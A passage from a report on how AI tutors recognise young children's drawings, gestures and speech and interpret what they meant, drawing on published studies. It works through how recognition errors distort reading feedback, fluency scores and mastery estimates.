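The biggest difficulty seems to be that young children draw the same symbol differently each time. Shaw compared people's recognition rates with 28 measures of how they drew. A correlation of −1 would mean that accuracy fell at a perfectly constant rate as the measure rose. Differences between a person's own versions of a symbol had the strongest correlations, at −0.87 for how the lines bent and −0.82 for overall shape, while the figure for stray marks was −0.51. The correlations probably pool young children with adults, in which case age could affect both how people drew and how accurately the program recognised their symbols. But they fit the way the program works, since a template matcher compares each new drawing with earlier examples and does best when they look alike.

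The strong correlation for rotation, also −0.82, is less convincing. Shaw measured rotation from the point where the finger first touched the screen, so a child who starts one triangle at the top and the next at the left corner would count as having rotated it, though $P would treat the two drawings as the same. Five- and six-year-olds varied about twice as much as adults on this measure.

The looser pairing in $P+ is a partial remedy. With the child's own templates, it scored 4 points higher than $P at age five and 7 points higher at age eight. Shaw also tried converting each stroke into a line, arc or circle before recognition. This worked for some simple drawings but failed on complicated ones, because the software couldn't reliably find the corners in children's drawings.

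In 2020, Shaw still listed a recogniser designed specifically for children as future work, although some tools for children existed by then. Shaw and colleagues describe EasySketch2, a drawing tutor tested with 70 children aged three to eight, which combines a recogniser with a second program that estimates how developed a child's drawing is. They report that it helped children draw better, but children can improve by practising with a tutor that often misreads their drawings, so this result doesn't make up for the missing accuracy figures.

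### Age and motor skill

A child's pencil control might predict recognition better than age does, because a six-year-old with good control may draw more clearly than a clumsy seven-year-old. In *Examining the Link between Children's Cognitive Development and Touchscreen Interaction Patterns*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested this with 28 children aged four to seven. To measure fine motor skill, they timed each child putting nine pegs into a board and taking them out again. They used a card-sorting task to measure executive function, the ability to plan and control one's actions. The children then drew each of the 20 symbols from the earlier study twice, giving $P one drawing as a template and one to recognise.

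The $P recogniser identified 33% of gestures correctly at age four, 59% at five, 67% at six and 76% at seven. The study included six five-year-olds, twice as many as the first study, so it usefully supports the earlier finding of low accuracy at that age. Accuracy correlated with motor skill (0.69), age (0.66), school grade (0.57) and executive function (0.46). Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers can use age or grade instead of testing motor skill and executive function.

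That seems right for planning a study, but age is a weak guide for a tutor working with one child. A correlation of 0.66 means that age accounts for about 44% of the variation in accuracy among these children. The link is probably weaker among children aged five to seven, because the four-year-olds did far worse than the rest. Among six-year-olds alone, the standard deviation was 16 percentage points. A tutor could learn more by asking the child to draw a few known symbols and checking how many it recognises.

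The same children also had to tap blue squares between an eighth and half an inch wide. The miss rate was about 26% at age five, 27% at six and 21% at seven. Most buttons in children's apps are larger, which should make misses much less common. Still, a tap may not record the answer a child meant to choose, especially when the answers are close together.

### Following a moving body

Software usually has to find a child's body before it can recognise a wave or a jump. This step, called pose estimation, locates joints such as the shoulder, elbow and wrist in each image and links them into a stick figure, often called a skeleton. Older systems mostly relied on depth cameras, which measure how far away each part of the scene is. The usual choice was Microsoft's Kinect, originally a games accessory. Its second version tracked 25 joints in three dimensions about thirty times a second.

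A classifier takes a second or two of joint positions and gives a probability to each movement on its list. The software may first centre the skeleton on the hips and divide all distances by the length of the trunk, so that small and large bodies produce similar numbers. This corrects for size but not for proportions. A six-year-old has a large head and short limbs for their height, and a position error of two centimetres distorts a short forearm more than a long one. Some classifiers work directly on the images instead of a skeleton, but what they learn still depends on the bodies in their training examples.

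The University of Florida also used a Kinect to record Kinder-Gator, a collection of child and adult movements. Researchers using the collection found that children aged five to nine moved faster, less smoothly and with less coordination than adults. Each difference can affect recognition. At thirty images a second, a hand moving at 1.5 metres a second travels five centimetres between images, so the software has fewer positions from which to reconstruct a quick wave. Jerky movement is hard to tell from tracking noise, and a filter that removes the noise may also remove part of the gesture. If a child's arms and legs don't move together in a jumping jack, the sequence may not resemble any adult example.

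Shaw and colleagues' survey describes a 2013 study in which children aged three to eight stood in front of a Kinect and made up body movements for controlling a menu. They showed little agreement about which movement should do what. A tutor that responds to gestures will therefore have to teach them to children or use ones that children already make, such as waving.

*ChildBot* (Efthymiou, Filntisis and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments in which 52 children played educational games in a room with four Kinects, several robots and a touchscreen. The software tried to recognise hand gestures, such as waving hello or beckoning a robot closer, and larger movements, such as miming an action. With four cameras, one can often see a hand that the child's body hides from another. The evaluation used the children's spontaneous behaviour during the games, which is closer to what a tutor has to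 handle than the carefully controlled recordings in the team's earlier work.

Efthymiou and colleagues report that the system recognised children's behaviour better than the earlier systems it was based on. But a school is unlikely to have four depth cameras around a table, and with only one camera, the software would more often miss a hand hidden behind the child's body.

A tutor's accuracy on a list of known gestures can be a poor guide to how often it will mistake other movements for gestures. Suppose a child makes 100 movements during a lesson, of which five are waves to the tutor and the rest are scratching, stretching and fidgeting. A system that catches 80% of the waves and mistakes 20% of the other movements for waves will report 23 waves, of which only four are real. Its precision is about 17%, despite a recall of 80%. A classifier needs plenty of examples of fidgeting and other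 ordinary movements to avoid mistaking them for gestures.

Body tracking can also help identify which child is speaking. ChildBot used its microphones to estimate the direction of a voice, then chose the tracked skeleton nearest to that direction as the speaker. This could distinguish two six-year-olds with similar voices, provided they aren't sitting shoulder to shoulder.

ChildBot and Kinder-Gator both used the Kinect, which Microsoft no longer makes. Pose software has improved a great deal and can now find joints in ordinary video from a laptop or tablet. Neither project measured how accurately this software places the joints of a seated six-year-old whose legs are under a table, which is the view most tutors would have.

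### Cubes, pointing and written work

A maths tutor may also need to recognise objects the child handles, as the Kid Space tutor does with its cubes and sticks. ChildBot's object tracker is an example of the older approach. Its developers gave it the shape and colour of each toy in advance. It searched each image for patches of the right colour, kept the largest and used the depth camera to work out which way the toy was facing.

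That works for following one red brick around a room, but it would be a bad way to count. Thirteen touching red cubes form a single red patch, and the tracker would ignore any smaller patches beside it. A system built for counting has to find every cube separately. If it has a 98% chance of finding each cube, and its misses are independent, it will find all thirteen only 77% of the time (0.98¹³). In practice, such a system tends to miss several cubes at once, when a sleeve covers a corner of the mat or the cubes are in a pile.

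To interpret pointing, the software has to relate the position of the hand to the positions of the objects. It usually extends a line along the finger and checks which object the line hits. If a child points from 30 centimetres away and the software gets the angle wrong by five degrees, the line lands 2.6 centimetres off, which is more than the width of many counting cubes. If the child touches the cube, the angle hardly matters, but the hand may hide the cube from the camera. A tutor can make pointing easier to interpret by spreading its choices out, for example by having the child point to one of three large pictures rather than one of thirteen cubes in a row.

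Vision-language models take an image and a written question and answer in words, so one model could count cubes, read a worksheet or describe a drawing. They don't need a list of templates, and they can use the rest of the page to interpret an unclear digit.

Context can also mislead a model. If a child writes "3 + 4 =" followed by a badly formed 1, the model may read the 1 as a 7 because 7 is the right answer. Whisper can make a similar mistake when a child misreads a word aloud, transcribing the word that fits the sentence instead. A tutor could guard against the handwriting error by cropping the image to the answer and asking the model to read only that, but the model would then lose the context that helps it read messy but correct answers.

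A photograph of finished work also leaves out information that a touchscreen records, such as the order of the strokes, where the child hesitated, and whether an 8 began as a 3. A vision-language model given a photograph has only the finished picture to go on, as did the 131 adults in the Florida study. Their scores for five-year-olds, 75% or 81%, are therefore a better guide to how such a model will perform than its scores on adult handwriting.

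None of the studies of drawing or movement described here included a vision-language model, and none measured how well software counts blocks or follows a pointing finger at ages five to eight. Today's models are far more capable than the recognisers in Shaw's comparison and may well read six-year-olds' numerals better than $P did. This would be fairly easy to check for the Florida symbols, because Shaw and colleagues published the viewers' results for each drawing. A developer with the drawings could compare a current model with those viewers on each symbol, including the backwards 2s.

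## Working out what the child meant

Before a tutor can reply, it has to determine whether the child spoke, whether the child has finished, and what the child was trying to do. Intel measured how well its software did this in a home trial of Kid Space, the maths tutor with the playmat and cubes. In figures from 2023, the software identified the child's intent with an F1 score of 94.2% from human transcripts, but only 73.1% with the best automatic recogniser. Language models can now use the tutor's question to interpret a misheard answer, but they may mistake what the child said for the expected answer.

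### Whether the child spoke

A voice activity detector usually gives each short slice of sound a probability of containing speech, and starts a clip once enough slices in a row pass a cut-off. Raising the cut-off keeps out noise such as scraping chairs, but also makes the detector miss quiet answers. One-word answers are the easiest to miss, because a word like "two" lasts only a fraction of a second.

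If the detector misses a child saying "two", the tutor registers only silence. A silent six-year-old may be thinking, nodding, counting under their breath or holding up two fingers, so designers have to choose how long the tutor should wait. *ELLA* (Antony, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a storytelling robot that ten children aged four to six used at home for eight days. The robot waited up to ten seconds for a child to start speaking, which gives a slow thinker time to respond but is a long wait for a child who has already answered.

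The detector can also pick up the wrong person. ELLA couldn't distinguish between speakers. In one session, a father repeated the robot's question to help his four-year-old. The boy mumbled something, and the robot replied, "Good question, Andrew!" The father's words had probably ended up in the boy's transcript. Some families hushed siblings or moved the robot to a bedroom.

### Whether the child has finished

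The simplest way to detect the end of a turn is a silence timer. *Everything Counts* (2025) explains that the system replies once a pause reaches the length the developer has set. This works badly for a child who thinks aloud. If a child counting thirteen cubes says "ten, eleven" and stops to find the next cube, a short timer ends the turn, and the tutor may take eleven as the answer.

In *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?*, a study of Turkish video calls, Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) explain that an agent with a fixed timer either interrupts people who pause partway through a turn or replies late to people who have finished. The longer a child's pauses, the longer the timer has to be to avoid interrupting, and a longer timer delays every reply. The rest of the system adds more delay. In *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a robot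 with a one-second timer typically replied after 2.6 seconds, because it also needed about half a second to compose a reply and a second to produce the speech.

Newer systems also use words to judge whether a speaker has finished, since a turn that ends in "and" is probably unfinished. Bayrak and colleagues found that a language model fine-tuned for this task distinguished pauses from turn endings better than two other text-based detectors. The timing of the speaker's recent talk was about as informative, and combining words and timing worked best. But words help less with short answers, because "eleven" can be a complete answer or the middle of a count.

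ELLA ended a child's turn after 1.5 seconds of silence, or after half a second if its software classified the child's words as complete. An early version took about ten seconds to reply, and in that time children talked over the robot or lost interest. The new version still interrupted children, including a six-year-old describing a roller coaster who had got as far as "it was so fun and". Antony and colleagues also saw the robot reply too late to keep a conversation going, so changing the timer's length wouldn't have fixed both problems.

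Ello says it shortens the wait after the child stops. Its language model writes several actions in one response, and the software carries out the first while the model is still writing the rest. The child therefore waits for about 30 tokens, or pieces of words, instead of the whole response. But Ello also reports that leading models take two to three seconds to produce their first token and then write about 30 a second. At that speed, the first action would still take at least three seconds, so the company must save time in other ways to reach its one-second target. One way it describes is to anticipate what the child will do next.

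A fast reply isn't evidence that the tutor let the child finish. But a tutor that composes its reply in half a second can use a longer silence timer than one that needs two seconds, and still reply just as soon.

### What the child was trying to do

Twelve children aged seven and eight each played one session in the Kid Space home trial. They produced 733 utterances averaging 2.3 words, and people labelled each utterance with one of 12 intents. Okur and colleagues had trained their intent classifier on 4,091 examples, written largely from the designers' scripts. Those examples averaged 4.5 words, so the children's utterances were about half as long as the designers had expected.

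Some turns were hard to label even from a perfect transcript. "Ah this is 70, 7" was an answer, but it looks like counting. "Yeah. Can we have some carrots?" agrees with the tutor and then goes off topic, but the classifier allows only one label. "Wow, that's a lot of red flowers" is an off-topic remark that uses words from the game. The classifier scored 98.8% on the designers' examples and 94.2% on the children's real speech. Adding speech from eleven of the children to the training data raised the average score on the twelfth to 96.5%.

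Automatic transcripts did far more damage. The table gives percentages for each recogniser.

| Source of transcript | Utterances with no usable transcript | Intent F1 on the rest | Intent F1 counting missed utterances as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | – | 94.2 |
| Whisper, medium | 4.4 | 76.5 | 73.1 |
| Whisper, small | 5.7 | 72.2 | 68.1 |
| Whisper, base | 7.1 | 64.7 | 60.0 |
| Google Cloud | 49.1 | 78.0 | 39.7 |
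| Rockhopper | 57.9 | 36.7 | 15.5 |

Google's service appears best in the third column and second worst in the fourth. Voice activity detection had discarded nearly half of the children's speech before it reached Google's recogniser. The clips that got through were probably louder and clearer than average, so the 78.0% doesn't show that Google understood children better than Whisper did. Whisper's few missing transcripts were often long, repetitive nonsense that the researchers had filtered out.

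The last column shows roughly what share of all the children's utterances the system understood. It is the third column multiplied by the share of utterances that produced a transcript. For Google, that is 78.0% × 0.509, or 39.7%. The most common intent accounted for 270 of the 733 utterances, so a program that always guessed it would be right about 37% of the time, only slightly less often than the Google pipeline.

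Many of the mistakes involved numbers, which a maths tutor most needs to get right. Google and all three versions of Whisper transcribed one child's "five" as "bye", and the classifier labelled Google's "bye" as a goodbye. "Fifteen" became "Mickey", which the classifier labelled as the child's name. "Twenty" became "Plenty", which it labelled as the child having enjoyed the game. Longer numbers seem to have been transcribed more reliably. Google and Whisper correctly transcribed "forty eight", "fifty one" and "seventy four", although these are selected examples, not a measured rate.

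Okur and colleagues also scored how well the system picked out names, colours and numbers. With the medium version of Whisper, it scored 94.1%, even counting missed speech. This is hard to reconcile with so many misheard numbers. The score may mostly reflect whether the software correctly labelled the words in the transcript, not whether the transcript contained the number the child said.

### The earlier school trial

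An earlier version of Kid Space ran in a school with twelve children, using games designed for ages five to eight. Okur and colleagues tested its intent classifier on two of the games. When the classifier used Google's transcripts instead of human ones, its F1 score fell from 91.8% to 75.8% in a planting game and from 97.4% to 84.7% in a watering game. These scores are not separately adjusted for undetected speech, so they are more comparable to the home trial's 78.0% than to its 39.7%. They also cover less than a third of the utterances recorded in each game.

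In the school study, errors lowered the tutor's scores for choosing a response much less than its scores for identifying intent. In a smaller test, speech recognition and intent errors together lowered the F1 score for choosing a response from 0.89 to 0.82 in the planting game and from 0.93 to 0.89 in the watering game. On the same speech, speech recognition errors alone had lowered the intent scores by 17 and 11 percentage points. The dialogue manager, which picks the response, doesn't rely on intent alone, so a wrong intent didn't always lead to a wrong reply.

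That is encouraging, but there were more responses than utterances (209 to 184 in the planting game), so some responses must have followed something other than speech. A tutor can also choose the right next step in a game without understanding the child.

### Using the question to interpret the answer

The Kid Space classifier used only the child's words, so it treated "bye" as a goodbye. A large language model can also be given the question the child was answering, "How many flowers?", and infer that the child probably said "five".

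Some invented numbers show why this works. After that question, children might say "five" a hundred times for every time they say "bye". If the recogniser transcribes twenty of those fives as "bye", and also gets the one real "bye" right, then twenty of its twenty-one "bye" transcripts were really "five". A model that always changed "bye" to "five" after this question would be right for about 95% of those transcripts.

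*Leveraging Large Language Models for Robot-Assisted Learning of Morphological Structures* (2025) gives a possible example from a robot for preschool children with language difficulties. The robot asked for an animal that lives in foreign countries, and a child said "tigel". The recogniser wrote "dig", but the language model replied, "Almost correct!" The developers present this as the model making up for poor recognition. They may be right, but an encouraging model might say "Almost correct!" to any wrong answer. One exchange can't rule that out.

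In *Large Language Models based ASR Error Correction for Child Conversations*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama language models to produce a corrected transcript from a recogniser's five best guesses. They used two sets of recordings, one of children talking to a science tutor (MyST) and one of 180 children aged two to thirteen talking with clinicians. The larger Llama model reduced the word error rate of an unadapted large Whisper model from 19.6% to 18.4% on MyST and from 55.2% to 52.6% on the clinical recordings.

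The gains from the language model were small, but they were largest for one-word utterances, where Whisper often wrote a similar-sounding word that made no sense in conversation. When Whisper had been fine-tuned on children's speech, the language model no longer helped overall, though it still improved the transcription of children's one-word utterances.

Adding earlier turns of the conversation made the corrections worse overall. With the fine-tuned Whisper and three earlier turns, the error rate on children's speech rose from 47.5% to 55.6%. Xu and colleagues suggest that mistakes in the earlier transcripts caused this. The model had also been trained on accurate transcripts of earlier turns but was then given faulty ones. A tutor, by contrast, has the exact text of its own question, and current language models are far more capable than the small ones in this test. The result is therefore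 a stronger reason to distrust transcripts of the child's earlier turns than to leave out the tutor's question.

### Hearing the expected answer

Using context to interpret unclear speech can also hide a child's mistake. Suppose a tutor asks a hundred children for 3 + 4, and eighty say "seven" and twenty say "eleven". If the recordings are so unclear that either word fits, a model that always chooses "seven" will be right 80% of the time, but it will mark all twenty wrong answers as correct, so the tutor will miss every child who needs help. Whisper causes the same problem in reading because it tends to correct misread words.

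Some recognisers accept a list of words to expect, a method called contextual biasing. Its best-known fault is over-biasing, which *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) defines as inserting listed words that are absent from the audio. *How to Recognize New Words* (2026) tested the effect of irrelevant words on the list. For one model, errors on target words rose by up to 17% in relative terms when the target word was also on the list, and by up to 55% when it wasn't. For another, the increases were up to 2% and 17%. These tests used general speech, not children's, but a target word missing from the list is much like a child's answer that the designers didn't expect.

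The safest hint to give the recogniser is therefore the kind of answer to expect, but not the answer itself. A list of all the numbers from zero to twenty would help it choose "five" over "bye" without favouring "seven" over "eleven". The list should also include phrases such as "I don't know" and "say it again", or the recogniser may transcribe these as numbers.

Hiding the correct answer from the system that interprets the child's speech is harder when that system is a language model, because it can work out 3 + 4 for itself. One solution is to show the sum only to the model that marks the answer, and not to the one that interprets the sound. The tutor could also keep several of the recogniser's guesses, as Xu and colleagues did, and ask the child again if both "seven" and "eleven" are near the top.

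A single model that works directly on the audio avoids faulty transcripts, but it may still be biased towards the answer it is offered. Okocha, Grant and Liu (2026) tested models on interviews with 22 children who stutter in *Reasoning Beyond Transcription*. Each model received a recording and a written statement, and had to classify the child's words as supporting the statement, contradicting it or doing neither. The best model working directly on the audio was right 68% of the time, compared with 74% for the best combination of Whisper and a text model.

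Several direct models were strongly biased towards answering "supported". One version of Audio Flamingo 3 recognised every supported statement but only 9% of the contradicted ones. If a tutor asked such a model whether the child had said "seven", the answer would nearly always be yes. Other direct models did much better, and Kimi-Audio caught 81% of the contradictions. Some text models were also biased towards "supported", so listening directly to the audio can't be the only cause. These were fairly small open models working on difficult recordings, and the large commercial voice models of late 2026 may behave differently. Developers can test for this bias by asking a model about answers that the child didn't give.

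### Adding cubes, taps and gestures

A maths tutor can also use what the child does to work out what they meant. In the home version of Kid Space, children could say a number or build it from cubes and sticks. In the school version, they could touch a number on a grid projected on the wall, or set out large flowerpots for tens and small ones for ones. If a child said "five" and touched the 5, the tutor could use the touch to identify the answer even if the speech was transcribed as "bye".

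Two imperfect sources can be quite reliable when they agree. Suppose speech recognition gets the number right 80% of the time and the camera 90%, and their errors are independent. Both will be right 72% of the time and both wrong 2% of the time. When they give the same number, it is right at least 97% of the time (72 / 74). But they will disagree in about a quarter of turns, and the tutor then has to ask again or decide which to trust. In practice, their errors may coincide, as when a child leans over the mat, muffling their voice and hiding the cubes.

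The Kid Space studies don't show how much the extra evidence helped. The home trial's intent scores cover only speech. The school trial's response scores include actions and objects, but Okur and colleagues didn't repeat the test without them.

The tutor also has to match a child's words with actions made at about the same time. It can't interpret "this one" without a record of what the child touched just before or after saying it. Ello's tutor records every turn, tap and screen change in one running log that both of its language models can read. A log like this could help the tutor connect the phrase with the tap.

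A tutor that responds only to words can miss what a child means, as one exchange with the robot ELLA shows. After a story about a pink axolotl (a kind of salamander), a four-year-old asked the robot to wait, ran to fetch her toy axolotl and held it up. The robot carried on explaining the word "gumption". Her remark would have looked off topic in a transcript, but she was talking about the story. Antony and colleagues suggest that future robots should treat objects and gestures as valid responses.

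### How children try to repair a misunderstanding

Children often work hard to be understood. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) watched eight children aged six to eleven play with talking toys built on language models. When a toy didn't respond properly, the children repeated themselves, changed their wording, spoke louder and held the toy closer. Some shook it or banged on its head.

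The toys responded to only one command for stopping, "go to sleep", though other wordings should have worked too. One boy tried "Go to bed" and then "can you go to bed for like two seconds". Afterwards he complained that the toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". The toys could hold an open-ended conversation, but they missed this obvious intent because the designers had tied stopping to a fixed phrase.

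Vague replies made misunderstandings harder to fix. A girl who asked a toy to continue a story got either silence or a question such as "What would you like to do today?" She couldn't tell from either whether the toy had missed her words, misunderstood them or switched off. She shook it and asked, "Are you awake now?"

The children who used ELLA slowed down, spoke louder and pronounced their words more carefully. They also said about 0.9 more words per turn in the second half of the trial than in the first. The researchers had told families that full sentences would help the robot, and some parents coached their children to use them. Growing confidence may also explain some of the change. Longer answers give a recogniser more speech to work with, but full sentences are demanding for a six-year-old when a single word such as "five" answers the question.

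A clear signal that the tutor has heard something can keep children from repeating themselves unnecessarily. The robot ELLA normally tilted its head while preparing a reply. When a loose cable stopped the movement, a six-year-old began repeating her answers because she wasn't sure the robot had heard. In a maths lesson, repeating an answer could cause a new error, since the tutor might take "five, five" for fifty-five.

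Parents often stepped in after recognition errors. When one error made ELLA say goodbye to a girl who had asked for another story, her parent explained that the robot must be really tired. A teacher with a whole class can't do this for every child. Without an explanation, children may take the failure personally. One four-year-old who missed a story because of a recognition error said of the robot, "she doesn't want to talk to me." Antony and colleagues recommend short explanations that blame the situation, such as noise that made it hard to hear.

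Neither study compared different ways of asking a child to try again. "Did you say five?" is quick, but a child may say yes just to move on. "Was that five or nine?" is less leading. If the tutor also shows both numbers on the screen, the child can tap one, and the tutor doesn't have to recognise the same difficult word again.

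## How recognition errors change the feedback a child gets

A reading tutor that mishears a child may correct a word the child read properly, miss a mistake, or fail to respond. At the accuracy Gao and colleagues measured for Whisper without a prompt, nearly half of the corrections given to a weak reader would be wrong, as would more than four fifths of those given to a strong reader. In one randomised trial, a tutor missed most mistakes, but much of its help didn't depend on catching them, and children who used it learned to read more words than classmates who read silently.

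### Five ways a turn can end

In this invented example, the page has the word "ship".

| Outcome | Child says | Tutor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer accepted | "ship" | Shows the next word |
| Right answer rejected | "ship" | "Try that one again" |
| Wrong answer accepted | "shop" | Shows the next word |
| Wrong answer corrected | "shop" | "This word is *ship*" |
| Child ignored | "ship", "shop" or "what's this one?" | Stays silent |

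If a tutor mishears a correct reading of "ship" and says "Try that one again", a six-year-old who has only just learned what *sh* sounds like may decide she got it wrong and switch to an incorrect reading, whereas an adult would probably blame the microphone. If the child repeats "ship" more loudly and the tutor accepts it, she may think the loudness made it right.

When the tutor accepts the misreading "shop", the child has no reason to look at the vowel again. If the tutor then moves on, she is no worse off than if she had been reading a book alone, where the mistake would also have gone uncorrected. If it says "Great reading!", it may do more harm, because it confirms the mistake.

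When a tutor accepts a correct answer, it reassures a child who was guessing, though acceptance is weaker evidence that she was right if the tutor accepts nearly everything. Silence is harder for a child to interpret. If she says "ship" too quietly for the voice activity detector to pick up, the tutor doesn't respond, and she may think she was wrong.

Detecting a real mistake helps only if the tutor's correction addresses that mistake. LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* describes a girl in New Mexico who stumbled over "usually" while using Amira, a widely used reading tutor. Amira had her repeat the word and spend time on its definition. Her mother, a teacher, said the girl knew what the word meant and had only failed to decode it.

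The wrong-feedback rate is the share of a child's turns after which the tutor responds wrongly because it misheard, missed or misread the child.

### One tutor, two readers

In the Dutch study, Whisper detected 31% of misread words (recall 0.31), and 54% of the words it flagged were actually misread (precision 0.54). At those rates, if a child misreads 10 words on a 100-word page, the tutor catches 3.1 of them on average and misses 6.9. It makes about 5.7 corrections in all (3.1 / 0.54), so about 2.6 are for words the child read correctly. This is a false-alarm rate of 2.9% across the 90 correctly read words.

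If a child misreads only 2 words in 100, the same tutor would catch 31% of the misread words and criticise 2.9% of the 98 the child read correctly.

| Per 100 words | Child who misreads 10 | Child who misreads 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes caught | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Mistakes let pass | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| Correct words criticised | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Share of corrections that are right | 54% | 18% |
| Wrong-feedback rate, counting each word as a turn | 9.5% | 4.3% |

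In general,

precision = rm / (rm + f(1 − m))

where r is recall, f is the false-alarm rate and m is the share of words the child misreads. As m shrinks, the false alarms stay roughly constant while the real catches disappear. The better reader gets less wrong feedback overall, but most of the corrections she does get are wrong.

A tutor that never corrected anyone would give wrong feedback 10% of the time to the weaker reader and 2% of the time to the stronger one. Compared with that, a tutor that listens for mistakes gives the weaker reader only slightly less wrong feedback and gives the stronger reader twice as much. These rates count a missed mistake and a false correction equally, though one may be worse than the other.

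The calculation also assumes that the tutor wrongly flags correct words equally often for both children. A fluent reader's speech is probably easier to recognise, so the true figure may be higher than 18%. But the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2.9% to about 0.6% for half of the corrections she receives to be right. With the best set-up in the Dutch study, which had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.70, only about 37% of them would be right.

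### Where to set the threshold

A stricter cut-off for flagging words catches more mistakes but also criticises more correct readings, as Petscher and colleagues found with SoapBox.

*Evaluating the Effect of Predicting Oral Reading Miscues* (Banerjee, Beck and Mostow, 2003) measured a similar trade-off for the Reading Tutor, the Carnegie Mellon University program that later became Amira. Its recogniser matched each child's speech against the words in the sentence and a list of likely misreadings. Lengthening the list has much the same effect as making the cut-off stricter. The test recordings came from 25 children in grades 1 to 4, who misread 482 words and read 9,147 correctly. The last column below is calculated from those counts.

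| What the recogniser listened for | Misread words caught | Correct words flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the words in the sentence | 21.6% | 2.4% | 32% |
| Also the beginnings of those words (the method then in use) | 24.7% | 4.3% | 23% |
| Also two predicted misreadings per word | 31.5% | 4.6% | 26% |
| Also every misreading predicted with a probability above 0.7 | 40.2% | 9.2% | 19% |
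| Also exactly the misreadings the children made | 42.5% | 2.9% | 44% |

More than three quarters of the words flagged by the method then in use had been read correctly. The last row shows an upper limit that no product could reach, because it requires knowing the mistakes in advance. Even then, the recogniser missed more than half of them. Many of the missed mistakes sounded close to the right word, such as "fog" for "frog" or "set" for "sent", and the recogniser was biased towards the right word. The designers had also set it to ignore mistakes on 36 small words such as "a" and "the", which halved the false alarms but excluded 30% of the mistakes.

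The best threshold for correcting a child depends on how much harm each error does. If criticising a correct word does k times as much harm as missing a mistake, the tutor should correct the child only when the probability of a mistake is above k / (k + 1). That threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally harmful and 75% if false criticism is three times as harmful. Corrections that are right only 18% of the time would be worth making only if a missed mistake did more than four times as much harm as a false correction.

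Designers who expect false criticism to discourage children let many mistakes pass. The Reading Tutor accepted more than 95% of correctly read words. Mostow, Nelson-Taylor and Beck (2013), in *Computer-Guided Oral Reading Versus Independent Practice*, compare it to an "infinitely patient but somewhat hard-of-hearing grandparent" who ignores most mistakes but helps when a child is stuck.

A designer can also make false corrections less harmful. *Giving Help and Praise in a Reading Tutor with Imperfect Listening*, by Mostow and Aist (1999), describes how the limits of speech recognition shaped the tutor's help and praise. The tutor typically helped by reading the word aloud, sounding it out or offering a rhyme, and the child could then reread the sentence or move on. A child who had read "ship" correctly and then heard the tutor say "ship" would lose a few seconds but would not have been told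 she was wrong.

Leniency suits story reading better than phonics. In a lesson on *sh*, a tutor that lets seven mistakes in ten pass is failing at its main job. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, can't settle how lenient a tutor should be. One of Gao and colleagues' set-ups had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.32, and another had 0.50 and 0.71. If a child misread ten words, the first would catch about three and wrongly criticise about one correctly read word, while the second would catch about seven and wrongly criticise about seven. The second has the higher F1, but a six-year-old working alone might well be better off with the first.

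### Fluency scores, levels and reports

Schools often measure reading fluency in words correct per minute, the number of words a child attempts in a minute minus the number misread. Missed mistakes raise the score and false alarms lower it, so the two at least partly cancel. With the recall and false-alarm rate above, they cancel exactly for a child who misreads about 4% of words.

Marking correct words wrong and accepting misread ones don't cancel out for every child. Suppose three children each attempt 60 words in a minute and misread 1, 6 and 20 of them. Their true scores are 59, 54 and 40, but the tutor would report about 58, 57 and 53. The gap between the strongest and weakest reader shrinks from 19 words to about five. In practice, a class's scores wouldn't bunch up this much, because weak readers are usually slower too and a tutor can measure speed fairly well. The risk of an inflated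 score is greatest for a child who reads fast and guesses.

The Reading Tutor used a similar measure to choose stories. It started each child at a level based on age, then moved the child up or down according to how many words a minute it accepted as correct. A fast guesser could move up to harder stories, make more mistakes and have most of those accepted as well, while a quiet child could move down to stories that were too easy.

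Mastery estimates have the same weakness. If a tutor counted a spelling pattern as learned after three correct readings in a row, and each misreading had a 69% chance of being accepted as correct, a child who got all three wrong would have a 33% chance of being marked as having learned the pattern. The real risk is probably higher, because a recogniser that transcribes "fin" as "thin" once is likely to do it again.

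Teachers then see the results on a dashboard without hearing the readings behind them. Accelerate's *Can an AI Tool That Listens Help Young Children Learn to Read?* (2026) summarises a study of LitLab, which scores recordings children make of themselves reading. Across 200 recordings, LitLab's scores differed from the average of two human raters by 6.7%, while the raters differed from each other by 3.1%. Each rater was therefore only about 1.6% from their shared average, and LitLab was roughly four times as far from it.

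A reading rate built from LitLab's practice data correlated at 0.52 with the state reading test. The researchers had expected a moderate link because the practice texts were short and untimed. A high rate suggested that a child was reading well, but a low one could come from a soft voice or a noisy room. Accelerate advises schools to use a proper screening test instead to find struggling readers.

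New Mexico's education department requires schools to assess pupils from kindergarten to second grade with Amira three times a year, though it now lets districts choose an alternative. Willis (2026) reports in *LCPS says Amira recordings deleted as district questions assessment's future* that board members and parents in Las Cruces have questioned the assessment's reliability. The district has turned off recording after parents raised privacy concerns, so a teacher who doubts a score can't replay the child's reading.

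### Errors that follow one child

Some recognition errors are close to random, such as those caused by a slamming door or a swallowed syllable. If a tutor wrongly rejects 3% of a child's correct words at random, it will reject about three on a 100-word page, though sometimes one and sometimes six. Over ten pages the rate settles near 3%, so a teacher comparing two children with this same error rate can mostly ignore the errors.

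If a tutor rejects "wain" for "rain" every time, a child who says *w* for *r* will be marked wrong however well he reads. When 12 words in every 100 contain an *r* he can't yet say, the tutor marks at least those 12 wrong. More practice doesn't average this out. After ten pages, the teacher has a wrong score that looks trustworthy because it is so consistent. Under the three-in-a-row rule, the tutor never counts him as having mastered any pattern that appears only in words with *r*.

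A child whose way of speaking causes recognition errors gets worse feedback than a child who meets the same number of random errors. A random rejection usually disappears on the second try. When the rejection comes from how the child speaks, it recurs, so he in effect has to change his speech before he can continue, even though he can read the word.

Accent can cause the same kind of repeated error. Schlosser (2026), in *Accent bias*, reports a University of Washington study in which Google and OpenAI models gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores than American and British speakers for reading the same script. The shared script isolates the effect of accent well, though the study concerned interviews and tests, not young children reading. Recognisers are also less accurate for some groups of children, so children in those groups are more likely to meet repeated errors.

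A repeated error can also raise a child's score. If a child says "fin" for "thin" and the recogniser always records "thin", nobody finds out that the child needs help with *th*.

### How children respond to corrections

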